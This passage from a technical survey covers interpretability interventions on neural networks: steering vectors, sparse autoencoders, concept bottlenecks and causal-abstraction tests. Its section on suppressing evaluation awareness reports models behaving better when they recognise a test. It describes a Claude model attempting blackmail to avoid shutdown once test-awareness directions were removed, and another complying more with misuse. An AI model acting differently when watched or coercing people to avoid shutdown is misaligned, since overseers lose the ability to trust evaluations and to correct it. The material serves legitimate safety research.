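where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight vector w then serves as the direction. In the small example, sentiment is the first number minus the second, so an ideal probe has w = (1, −1) and ignores length completely. Adding this w to the activations, however, raises sentiment by 2 and lowers length by 1. The best direction for reading a concept is thus not always the best one for changing it.

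*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses a theoretical result about next-token prediction to explain both reading and writing directions with the same linear structure. According to Lee and colleagues, other researchers have shown that the two directions coincide if one measures angles in a suitable way, but the proof covers only the last layer, and most interventions take place in earlier layers.

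### Finding directions without labelled examples

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance. In the standard form given by Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, it has an encoder E, a decoder D and an offset b:

z = σ(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

Here σ is usually a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each latent. The decoder has one direction per latent and adds these directions up, each multiplied by its number in z. Training minimises

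‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises differences between the copy ĥ and the original. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which favours solutions with few active latents. λ sets the balance between them. Instead of using the second term, some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest values in z.

For example, suppose the three arrows at 120 degrees from the discussion of superposition are both the rows of E and the columns of D, and b = 0. If h is the first arrow, its dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns exactly the first arrow. If the first two concepts are active together, the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the copy has the right direction but only half the length. The method works best when few concepts are active at once.

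People or language models name the latents after training, based on the inputs that activate them, but a latent with a convincing name may still have little influence on the output. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with an SAE of 65,536 latents for an image encoder. They gave a model that describes images a plain white picture, set one latent to a fixed value, and asked the model to describe the picture in one word. They then measured how closely the word matched the latent's name.

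| Latents | Share of the SAE (%) |
|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 18.84 |
| Interpretable only | 19.87 |
| Steerable only | 25.03 |
| Neither | 36.26 |

The table divides the latents at the average scores, so 18.84% is the share above average on both properties, not the share that meets some absolute standard. The weak relationship between the two properties is more informative. If they were unrelated, about 17% of the latents would still be above average on both. Many concepts also had no latent. The SAE covered 96.3% of a small set of visual concepts but only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words.

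### Adding, projecting out and clamping

Once there is a direction, it is convenient to rescale it to length 1. Let v be this unit vector. The dot product v·h, called the projection of h on v, measures how strongly h represents the concept. Three operations change it:

- **Adding:** h′ = h + αv
- **Projecting out:** h′ = h − (v·h)v
- **Clamping to c:** h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) stands for positive sentiment. The projection of h = (2, 1) onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The table also gives the results for (4, 2), whose projection is 4.

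| Operation | Result for (2, 1) | Projection | Result for (4, 2) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Add 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (5.8, 4.4) | 7 |
| Project out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| Clamp to 5 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (4.6, 2.8) | 5 |

Adding and clamping give the same result on one input but not on the other, as in the two-unit network with a and b. Clamping is better when the experiment requires a known value, while adding is enough if the aim is only to shift the tone.

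Projecting out is the same as clamping to 0, which may not be a neutral value. If neutral reviews have an average projection of 2, projecting out makes them look negative. Clamping to the average avoids this problem, just as mean ablation does for components.

All three operations leave the component perpendicular to v unchanged. For the first input, the projection on (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1 under each operation. But a concept with direction (1, 0) is not perpendicular to v, so adding 3v would raise its reading from 2 to 3.8.

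With an SAE, one can change a number in z and decode the result, but this also adds the SAE's reconstruction error. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, note that the same value can have very different effects on different prompts. They therefore set the chosen latent to a multiple of the largest latent value on that input, which makes it dominant.

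Tallini and colleagues tested difference-of-means steering on film reviews, trying to turn positive continuations negative. They compared it with their own method, Locus, which keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions for relevant words and adds it only at selected attention heads. A lower positivity score means more negative text.

| Model | Positivity: unsteered | Difference of means | Locus | Perplexity: unsteered | Difference of means | Locus |
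|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.009 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.658 | 0.365 | 0.007 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama-8B | 0.675 | 0.318 | 0.119 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 13.6 |

The plain method roughly halved the score with almost no increase in perplexity. Locus nearly eliminated positive text in two of the models, but its perplexity was at least 60% higher than the unsteered model's. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed under either method. In one example, Llama-8B continued a sentence about the actor James Cagney with a complaint that his character kills a dog for shock value.

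The same method can produce directions for character traits. Chen and colleagues proposed these "persona vectors" in 2025, partly to monitor models. Monitoring only requires reading the projection, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A rising projection on the sycophancy vector would be a warning that the model is becoming more inclined to flatter. Changing a trait is harder. On persona data from Chen and colleagues, difference-of-means steering against sycophancy lowered the score from 57.0 to 41.5 in DeepSeek-7B but raised it slightly in Llama-8B, from 80.9 to 82.5.

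### Swapping one concept for another

A language model's vocabulary is another source of named directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that finds a direction for every token. Each direction is the change in the activations that would make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. The method uses the network's sensitivity averaged over a thousand prompts, much as Cui and colleagues do to predict the effect of a weight edit. It needs no labelled examples, but it covers only concepts that a single token can name.

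To exchange one concept for another, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and multiplying h by it gives the amount of each direction in h, even if the two directions aren't perpendicular. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and the second direction is (0.8, −0.6), the vector (2, 1) contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second. Swapping these amounts gives (2.2, −0.4). The swap doesn't change any part of h that lies outside the span of the two directions.

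Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" never appears, but the direction for "spider" is active in the model's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped that direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6". On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

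Gurnee and colleagues compared these animal swaps with direct swaps of the answers to test whether the "spider" direction already contains a little of "8". The animal swaps took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

They also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. After a swap from France to China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The directions for number words were only weakly active before the swap, so the model may represent small numbers in some other way.

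Bhalla and colleagues had earlier found that simpler methods based on the vocabulary steered text towards concrete topics more successfully than SAEs or probes. They suggest that probes pick up accidental correlations in their training examples and that many SAE latents are mislabelled. All these interventions often made the text less coherent.

### Building the concepts in

One can also design a network around concepts rather than search for them in a finished network. A concept bottleneck model computes one variable for each concept that people have chosen, then predicts its answer from these variables. A model that identifies birds might have variables for wing colour and beak shape, and it is trained to predict both these concepts and the species. If the value for wing colour is wrong, a person can correct it and have the model predict the species again.

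Correcting a concept requires choosing a value for its variable, z. The model usually estimates the concept's probability as σ(z), so complete certainty would require an infinite z. In practice, people set z to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in the data.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that such variables can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, because training requires each one to predict its concept but does not prevent it from encoding anything else. A variable might be 3 for red wings and −3 for other wings, plus a tenth of the bird's size. Its sign would still give the colour correctly, and later layers could recover the size by subtracting the 3 or −3. Setting the variable by hand would then also change the size that those layers use.

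To measure this leakage, they left some attributes off the concept list and tested how much the variables reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the listed concepts already reveal. They also built a stricter version that requires each variable to be predictable from its concept alone.

| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary network (%) | Concept bottleneck (%) | Strictest version (%) | Accuracy: concept bottleneck (%) | Strictest version (%) |
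|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

There was little leakage to begin with on the bird and animal photographs. On MPI3D, the concept bottleneck leaked almost as much as a network without one. It also retained some information irrelevant to the task.

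Leakage can make interventions harmful. Correcting many concepts in ordinary concept bottleneck models sometimes increased the error, because each correction also overwrote information that the model was using. The stricter version avoids this, but loses accuracy when the listed concepts do not determine the answer. Its accuracy of 24.9% on MPI3D is an extreme case, because the experiment deliberately used a task that could not be solved from the concepts alone. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider the loss a defect, because the other models reach their higher accuracy by using information that the concept names do not reveal. Choosing a level of intervention can therefore involve a trade-off between readable variables and a complete account of the computation.

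Kulkarni and colleagues combine the two approaches. They delete the least useful latents from an SAE and train a small concept bottleneck beside it for concepts the user wants but the SAE lacks. By their own measures, this improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% on average.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

Developers now use concept-level interventions in safety testing. A model may behave better when the situation looks like a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking the model whether it is being tested reveals the test. Developers can instead look for signs of this awareness in the model's activations. Suppressing the relevant directions shows how the model behaves when it represents the situation less strongly as a test.

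System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have begun to include such experiments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports steering with both SAE latents and directions from contrasting phrases, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real one. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering along these directions made the model say less often that it was in a test, and sometimes led to more misaligned responses.

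Gurnee and colleagues tested the same model in a scenario where it plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The unmodified model stated that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

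In the other 167 runs, the model still did not attempt blackmail, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. Removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "sham" may also have weakened considerations other than recognition of the test, because these words apply to dishonesty in general.

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a milder effect. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the card, suppressing directions for test awareness and related concepts made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. It had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with this steering, misaligned behaviour was rarer than in two earlier Claude models without it.

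Results for openly available models vary more. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks. With hypothetical tasks, however, steering towards test awareness increased harmful compliance. A model may treat a test as a reason to behave well or as a sign that its actions have no real consequences, so correctly identifying a direction as test awareness is not enough to predict how steering along it will change behaviour.

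### What a name leaves open

A concept-level intervention has a name and a strength, so a person can understand it without reading any weights. It is also reversible, because once the researcher stops adding the vector, the model works exactly as before on the next input. This makes it easy to compare several strengths. Researchers can also use the same direction to monitor the model without intervening.

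A direction's name comes from the examples or words used to find it, and may be a poor guide to its effects. For example, researchers obtained emotion vectors for Claude Mythos Preview by comparing its activations on stories about characters with different emotions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, strengthening the vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while strengthening those for negative emotions reduced them.

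A correctly named direction can also control only some uses of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks, but the swap affected only those that required the model to name the language or reason about it.

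A monitor that reads the "Spanish" direction would thus be correct in every case, but someone using the direction to control the model would succeed in some tasks and fail in others. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) says the field still needs criteria to distinguish a concept that a model encodes from a feature that only correlates with that concept.

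## When does a concept-level intervention match what the network computes?

A researcher who calls a direction "Spanish" is proposing that the network has a variable with this meaning and that later computations use it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a proposal is correct. The researcher writes a simple model of the task that includes the variable. The proposal is correct if changing the variable in the simple model and changing the corresponding activations in the network always have matching effects.

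Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that a complete list of a network's weights and activations explains nothing to a person, even though every one of them can be inspected. A second, simpler model can explain the network, provided it reflects how the network works and isn't just plausible. They also show that ablation, activation patching, SAEs and steering all fit into the theory of causal abstraction.

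### Intervening and translating in either order

Call the network L, for low-level, and the simple model H, for high-level. H has a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. A map τ translates activations of the network into values of these variables. In the form given by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the condition is essentially

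τ(L(x | do(i))) = H(τ(x) | do(τ(i)))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. The left side means intervening in the network, letting it run and translating the result. The right side means translating the input and the intervention first, then running H. If both sides always agree, H is a causal abstraction of L.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how to test whether a concept-level intervention matches what a network computes. The numbers here are slightly different. A network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher picks a place in the network that might hold S, then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 1), which give outputs of 6 and 10. The researcher then runs the base input again,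 with the activations at the chosen place copied from the source run. If that place holds S, the copying sets S to 9, so the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds something else, the output would be different.

| What the chosen place holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a and b, as separate numbers | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 6 = 7 |
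| a + b + c | 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

This kind of swap is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction of the resulting output. One correct prediction is only weak evidence for H. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. H is a causal abstraction of the network if the prediction is correct for every pair and a similar test succeeds for c. Real networks rarely pass completely, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that H predicts.

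An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the addition example, a swap that changes nothing still gives the predicted output whenever the base and source have the same S, as 6.7% of pairs do. If the output is only "yes" or "no", the baseline is usually much higher.

In their main experiment, Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge how one sentence relates logically to another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time, while an older type of network was right 46% of the time. The BERT-based network partly matched a tree-shaped model of the logic, but the weaker one showed no such structure. We would expect this pattern if the test detects how a network solves a task, though two networks are a small sample.

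### Learning which subspace to swap

Swapping whole neurons fails if the network spreads S over several of them. Suppose the addition network has two hidden units,

h1 = 0.8S − 0.6c

h2 = 0.6S + 0.8c

and computes its output as y = 0.2h1 + 1.4h2, which equals S + c. The base has S = 3 and c = 3, and the source has S = 9 and c = 1.

| Copied from the source | (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
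| h1 | (6.6, 4.2) | 7.2 |
| h2 | (0.6, 6.2) | 8.8 |
| h1 and h2 | (6.6, 6.2) | 10 |
| The projection on (0.8, 0.6) | (5.4, 7.8) | 12 |

Only the last swap gives 12. The direction (0.8, 0.6) holds S, and the perpendicular direction, which the swap leaves alone, holds c.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It rotates the activations of both inputs with a matrix, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. If P is the projection onto the chosen subspace, the new activations are

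h′ = h_base − P h_base + P h_source

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the outputs agree with H as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. H computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. DAS found a subspace for each of these intermediate results, with an IIA of 100%. It also reached 100% in a fine-tuned language model, for a variable that records whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal".

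IIA was perfect for both subspaces, so it could not show on its own that they represented different things. The subspace in the language model could be split into separate representations of the two words, so it held the inputs to the relation, like the network that stores a and b separately. The subspace in the equality network could not be split this way and held the relation itself.

Results vary more in larger models. The table gives IIA at the best layer for two variables, the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question and the carry in a two-digit addition. The figures come from a benchmark reported in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026).

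| Variable and model | Random subspace (%) | All activations at one place (%) | DAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Gemma-2-2B | 33 | 77 | 93 |
| Position, Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 68 | 91 |
| Carry, Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 35 | 35 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 45 | 65 |

The low scores for the carry have more than one possible explanation. The models may add without computing the carry that people use on paper, or they may represent it in a form that a single subspace at one location cannot capture.

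Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the output that H predicts after a swap, so researchers don't need to write a complete algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, they only need to list the possible answers and state that the base should take over the position chosen in the source. Muratore and Mathis's method then trains the subspace to reproduce the model's own answers, even when they are wrong.

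A subspace can be trained on the model's own answer probabilities or on the correct answers, and the two give different results on science questions that Gemma-2-2B sometimes gets wrong. When the model has answered the source question incorrectly, a swap should carry over the incorrect choice. It did so in 85.9% of cases after training on the model's probabilities and in 72.1% after training on the correct answers. Correct answers describe the task, so a subspace fitted to them can miss what the network computes when it makes a mistake.

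### One value, many activation patterns

H treats all activation patterns that represent S = 9 as the same. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) uses the mathematical term for such a set, the fibre over that value. Grouping the patterns is safe only if they all have the same effect on whatever H describes.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) illustrate the problem with a medical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which they take to lower it. Suppose that 10 more units of LDL raise a risk score by 2, and 10 more units of HDL lower it by 1. Raising total cholesterol by 20 units then raises the score by 4 if the increase is all LDL, and lowers it by 2 if it is all HDL. The manipulation "raise total cholesterol by 20 units" is ambiguous because it has no single effect on the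 score unless we specify which part to raise.

A concept in a network can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a network stores a and b separately and computes a + 2b + c. Someone who believes it uses S = a + b sets S to 9 while c is 3. The output is 17 if they do this with a = 4 and b = 5, but 13 if they use a = 8 and b = 1. In a network that computes a + b + c, both choices give 12, so setting S to 9 has a definite effect even though a and b are stored separately.

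The formal condition rules out ambiguous concepts because it must hold for every intervention that translates to S = 9. But IIA is an average, so it can be fairly high even if some patterns for a value behave differently from the rest. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that interchange interventions use only values that the network reaches on actual inputs. Adding a steering vector or clamping a direction may produce a pattern that no input would, and a high IIA is no evidence about the effect of that pattern.

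A direct check is to take several sources that share a value of the concept and swap each into the same base. If the outputs differ, the concept is too coarse and needs splitting, much as doctors measure LDL and HDL separately. The directions for "fake" and "sham" in Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment would fail such a check if they stood for both staged scenarios and dishonesty. (Stability, in the philosopher James Woodward's sense, is a separate matter: even an unambiguous change can have an effect that depends on background conditions.)

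### Swaps that work through the wrong pathway

A swap can also give the predicted output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that subspace patching is prone to this kind of illusion. A network with three hidden units illustrates their argument:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2h2 + h3

The output always equals x, and only h3 contributes to it. The unit h1 tracks x but has no connection to the output. The unit h2 is connected to the output but dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input.

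If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, swapping the projection on the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the base's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and y from 1 to 5. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from h1 and passes it on through h2, a pathway that carries nothing on ordinary inputs. The direction therefore does not normally carry x to the output, although the swap gives exactly the result we would expect if it did.

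Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), their main point is that an intervention is not wrong just because it changes activations in ways that do not affect the output.

The addition network supports this point. Its direction for S is partly made of a direction that does not affect the output:

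(0.8, 0.6) = 0.1 × (7, −1) + 0.1 × (1, 7)

Moving the hidden units along (7, −1) leaves 0.2h1 + 1.4h2 unchanged. But the swap needs that part to distinguish S from c, and without it the output would be 10 instead of 12. The dormant unit makes the three-unit case suspicious. Recording h2 on ordinary inputs would show that it is never 2.

The dispute is partly about what the swap is meant to show. The three-unit network does have a variable x that determines y, and the swap does control y. The error is about where x is, which matters to someone who wants to explain the network or edit the weights that compute y.

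*Parasite Features* describes a case harder to detect, because both directions are active on ordinary inputs but belong to different concepts. Imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. It also has a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but doesn't connect to anything later in the network. Let n be the direction that controls the verb, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Someone tests the false hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb.

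Suppose we describe the activations with two new coordinates, u = g and w = n − g. This linear map loses no information.

| Activations | g | n | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Base with u copied from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the swap, n is 1 and the model writes "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. The activations are the ones that "The women" would produce, so they don't look unusual. In this example, an ordinary run would reveal the mistake, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A score based only on swaps from feminine to masculine subjects and back would not include that run.

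Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS finds such parasite features in practice, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a feature must pass the interchange test to match what the network computes, but that passing is not enough to show a match.

### Maps flexible enough to match anything

Causal abstraction does not require rotations or other linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if nonlinear maps are allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations, and that for every possible output, there are activations from which the later layers produce it.

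Roughly, such assumptions make a match possible because a sufficiently flexible map can work as a lookup table if every input leaves a unique pattern in the activations. For the pattern of (4, 5, 1), the map lists S = 9, whether or not the network ever adds 4 and 5. After a swap, the reverse map has to turn S = 9 and c = 3 back into activations, and it can choose ones that make the later layers output 12. The map then does the addition, and the network provides only distinct patterns and activations that produce each output.

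Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which cannot have learned an algorithm. With non-linear maps, IIA exceeded 80% on the task of comparing two pairs of objects. IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised language models on the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The maps could also match the smallest trained Pythia models to the algorithm, although these models cannot do the task.

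The proof implies that unrestricted maps can find any variable in any network, but linear maps may miss variables that a network represents non-linearly. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how flexible a map should be. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect IIA as training progressed. The complexity of the map needed may therefore be evidence about what the network computes, and an IIA is more informative if researchers also report how well the same kind of map does on an untrained copy of the network.

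One response is to keep the map linear. Muratore and Mathis do this because a non-linear match would be weaker evidence. The restriction rules out the lookup table, but the example of "man" and "woman" shows that it does not rule out every false match. It is uncertain whether it also rules out many real variables. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can store the items of a list along the same directions and use the size of each vector to record the item's position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, but some required several dimensions at once.

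In a different response, Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an old philosophical problem, that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if any mapping counts. They accept this conclusion for a minimal sense of "implement", because a researcher could in principle use even a contrived map to work out how to intervene on the network to get the result that H predicts. They see no reason to ask for more if the aim is to control one fixed behaviour on known inputs.

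People usually also want to know what a network will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training, and a good explanation should help predict this. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the two pairs show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child has learned a general algorithm for comparing relations, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that works as a lookup table gives no reason to expect this, because it has no entries for arrows.

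Some evidence suggests that variables found with linear maps pass this harder test. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which such variables helped to predict whether a language model would get altered versions of a task right, for example when a price was in Turkish lira. They also say that the contrived maps are very hard to find, but this is a weak defence because Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached 100% with such maps on untrained language models. Requiring generalisation is more convincing, but it changes the question from whether the variables match the network to how far the match extends.

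### Finding the inputs where a match fails

A single IIA score does not show which inputs the hypothesis holds for. An IIA of 80% could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong for every input, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in four steps.

1. Keep only inputs that the model answers correctly.
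2. Find a candidate subspace or location for the variable.
3. Link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, and search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The first test used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(p and q) or r" for three true-or-false statements. One location seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. But the swaps worked well among inputs for which "p and q" was false, where the answer is r. This suggests that the location held r. For random pairs of inputs, a location that holds only r would give an IIA of about 81%, so a score near 80% doesn't establish that a location holds the final answer.

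When they repeated the procedure at other locations, they recovered the intermediate result "p and q" and then p itself. So the model seemed to follow the formula as written rather than the equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)", which has different intermediate values.

The next test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the relevant statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs had a link. The hypothesis held for the first three positions and the last one, but not for the six in between. Selecting new inputs by this rule gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them with a classifier on SAE latents gave 98%.

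Selecting inputs in this way raises IIA by design, so the selection rule has to make sense and work on new inputs. A high IIA within a group can also be uninformative. Li, Tan and colleagues tested a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city, and its IIA was only 14.3%. Within a group of English-speaking cities, and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones, IIA was about 98%. But swapping English for English should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would also pass that test. They rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

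Muratore and Mathis found another limit that depends on the inputs. They derived their subspace for the position of the correct option from questions that label the options with letters. Swaps from questions with digit labels into questions with letter labels worked 92–96% of the time. When the base question had digit labels, fewer than half of the swaps worked, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The subspace therefore contains the position for both kinds of label, but the model does not rely on it alone when it has to answer with a digit.

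### How certain is an IIA score?

Researchers normally compute IIA from a sample of swaps, so it has a margin of error. Asiaee treats it as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance, the true value lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 1,000 swaps the margin is then 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400 swaps. Two methods with scores of 90% and 92% on 1,000 swaps each may therefore be equally good.

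This formula no longer holds if the researcher stops when the score looks good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. The simplest version gives wide intervals. A more efficient one narrows faster when the results vary little, and typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in his experiments. It also lets a researcher test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, with weights that correct for the uneven sampling.

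Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images and checked whether both versions gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the versions agreed on 99.0% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify an agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The network and its simplification were the same in both cases, so an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret without knowing how the swaps were chosen.

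Asiaee stresses that the guarantee covers the estimate, not the hypothesis behind it. With a flexible enough map, even an untrained network could have a certified interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) close to 100%.

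## Are concept-level interventions more stable than the others?

A swap test covers one network and one set of inputs. Researchers usually want an intervention to keep its effect when these change, for example when a prompt is reworded, the network is trained further or a newer model replaces it. One argument for intervening on concepts, which has its roots in philosophy, is that concepts should survive such changes better than weights or neurons do.

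### The case for higher-level causes

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Scarlet" describes the triangle more precisely, but "red" better identifies the cause of the pecking, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. "Coloured" would be too broad, since the pigeon ignores blue triangles.

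Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, distinguishes three properties of a causal relationship that matter when choosing a level. A relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. It is proportional if changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect and the cause is described without irrelevant detail, as with "red" in the pigeon example. It is specific in one sense if the cause gives fine control over the effect, and in another if the relationship comes close to one cause with one effect. An intervention with many off-target effects is unspecific in the second sense.

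A cause can have one of these properties without the other. The pigeon pecks at the red triangle whatever its shade, but may ignore it if it has just eaten. A higher-level cause doesn't depend on the details it leaves out, but it can depend on other conditions. Similarly, a concept-level intervention may not depend on which neurons represent the concept, yet fail on a different prompt.

A coarse variable can also hide differences that matter. If the pigeon pecked twice at scarlet and once at crimson, "red" would no longer determine how many times it pecks, just as total cholesterol doesn't determine the risk of heart disease.

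Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that, without better limits on which variables are allowed, Woodward's account either gives no reason to prefer a higher level or favors one so high that the explanation is nearly empty. For example, "a stimulus that makes the pigeon peck" is a very stable cause of pecking but explains nothing. "The direction that makes the model refuse" is partly empty in the same way, because it names the effect and not what the model represents. In his talk *Levels*, Woodward links the choice of level to which variables are most useful for explaining a particular system. That has to be settled by experiment in each case.

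### Why a weight has no identity across networks

The argument for concepts is strongest when comparing different networks. An MLP layer with m hidden units computes

y = u₁ ReLU(v₁·x) + u₂ ReLU(v₂·x) + … + u_m ReLU(v_m·x)

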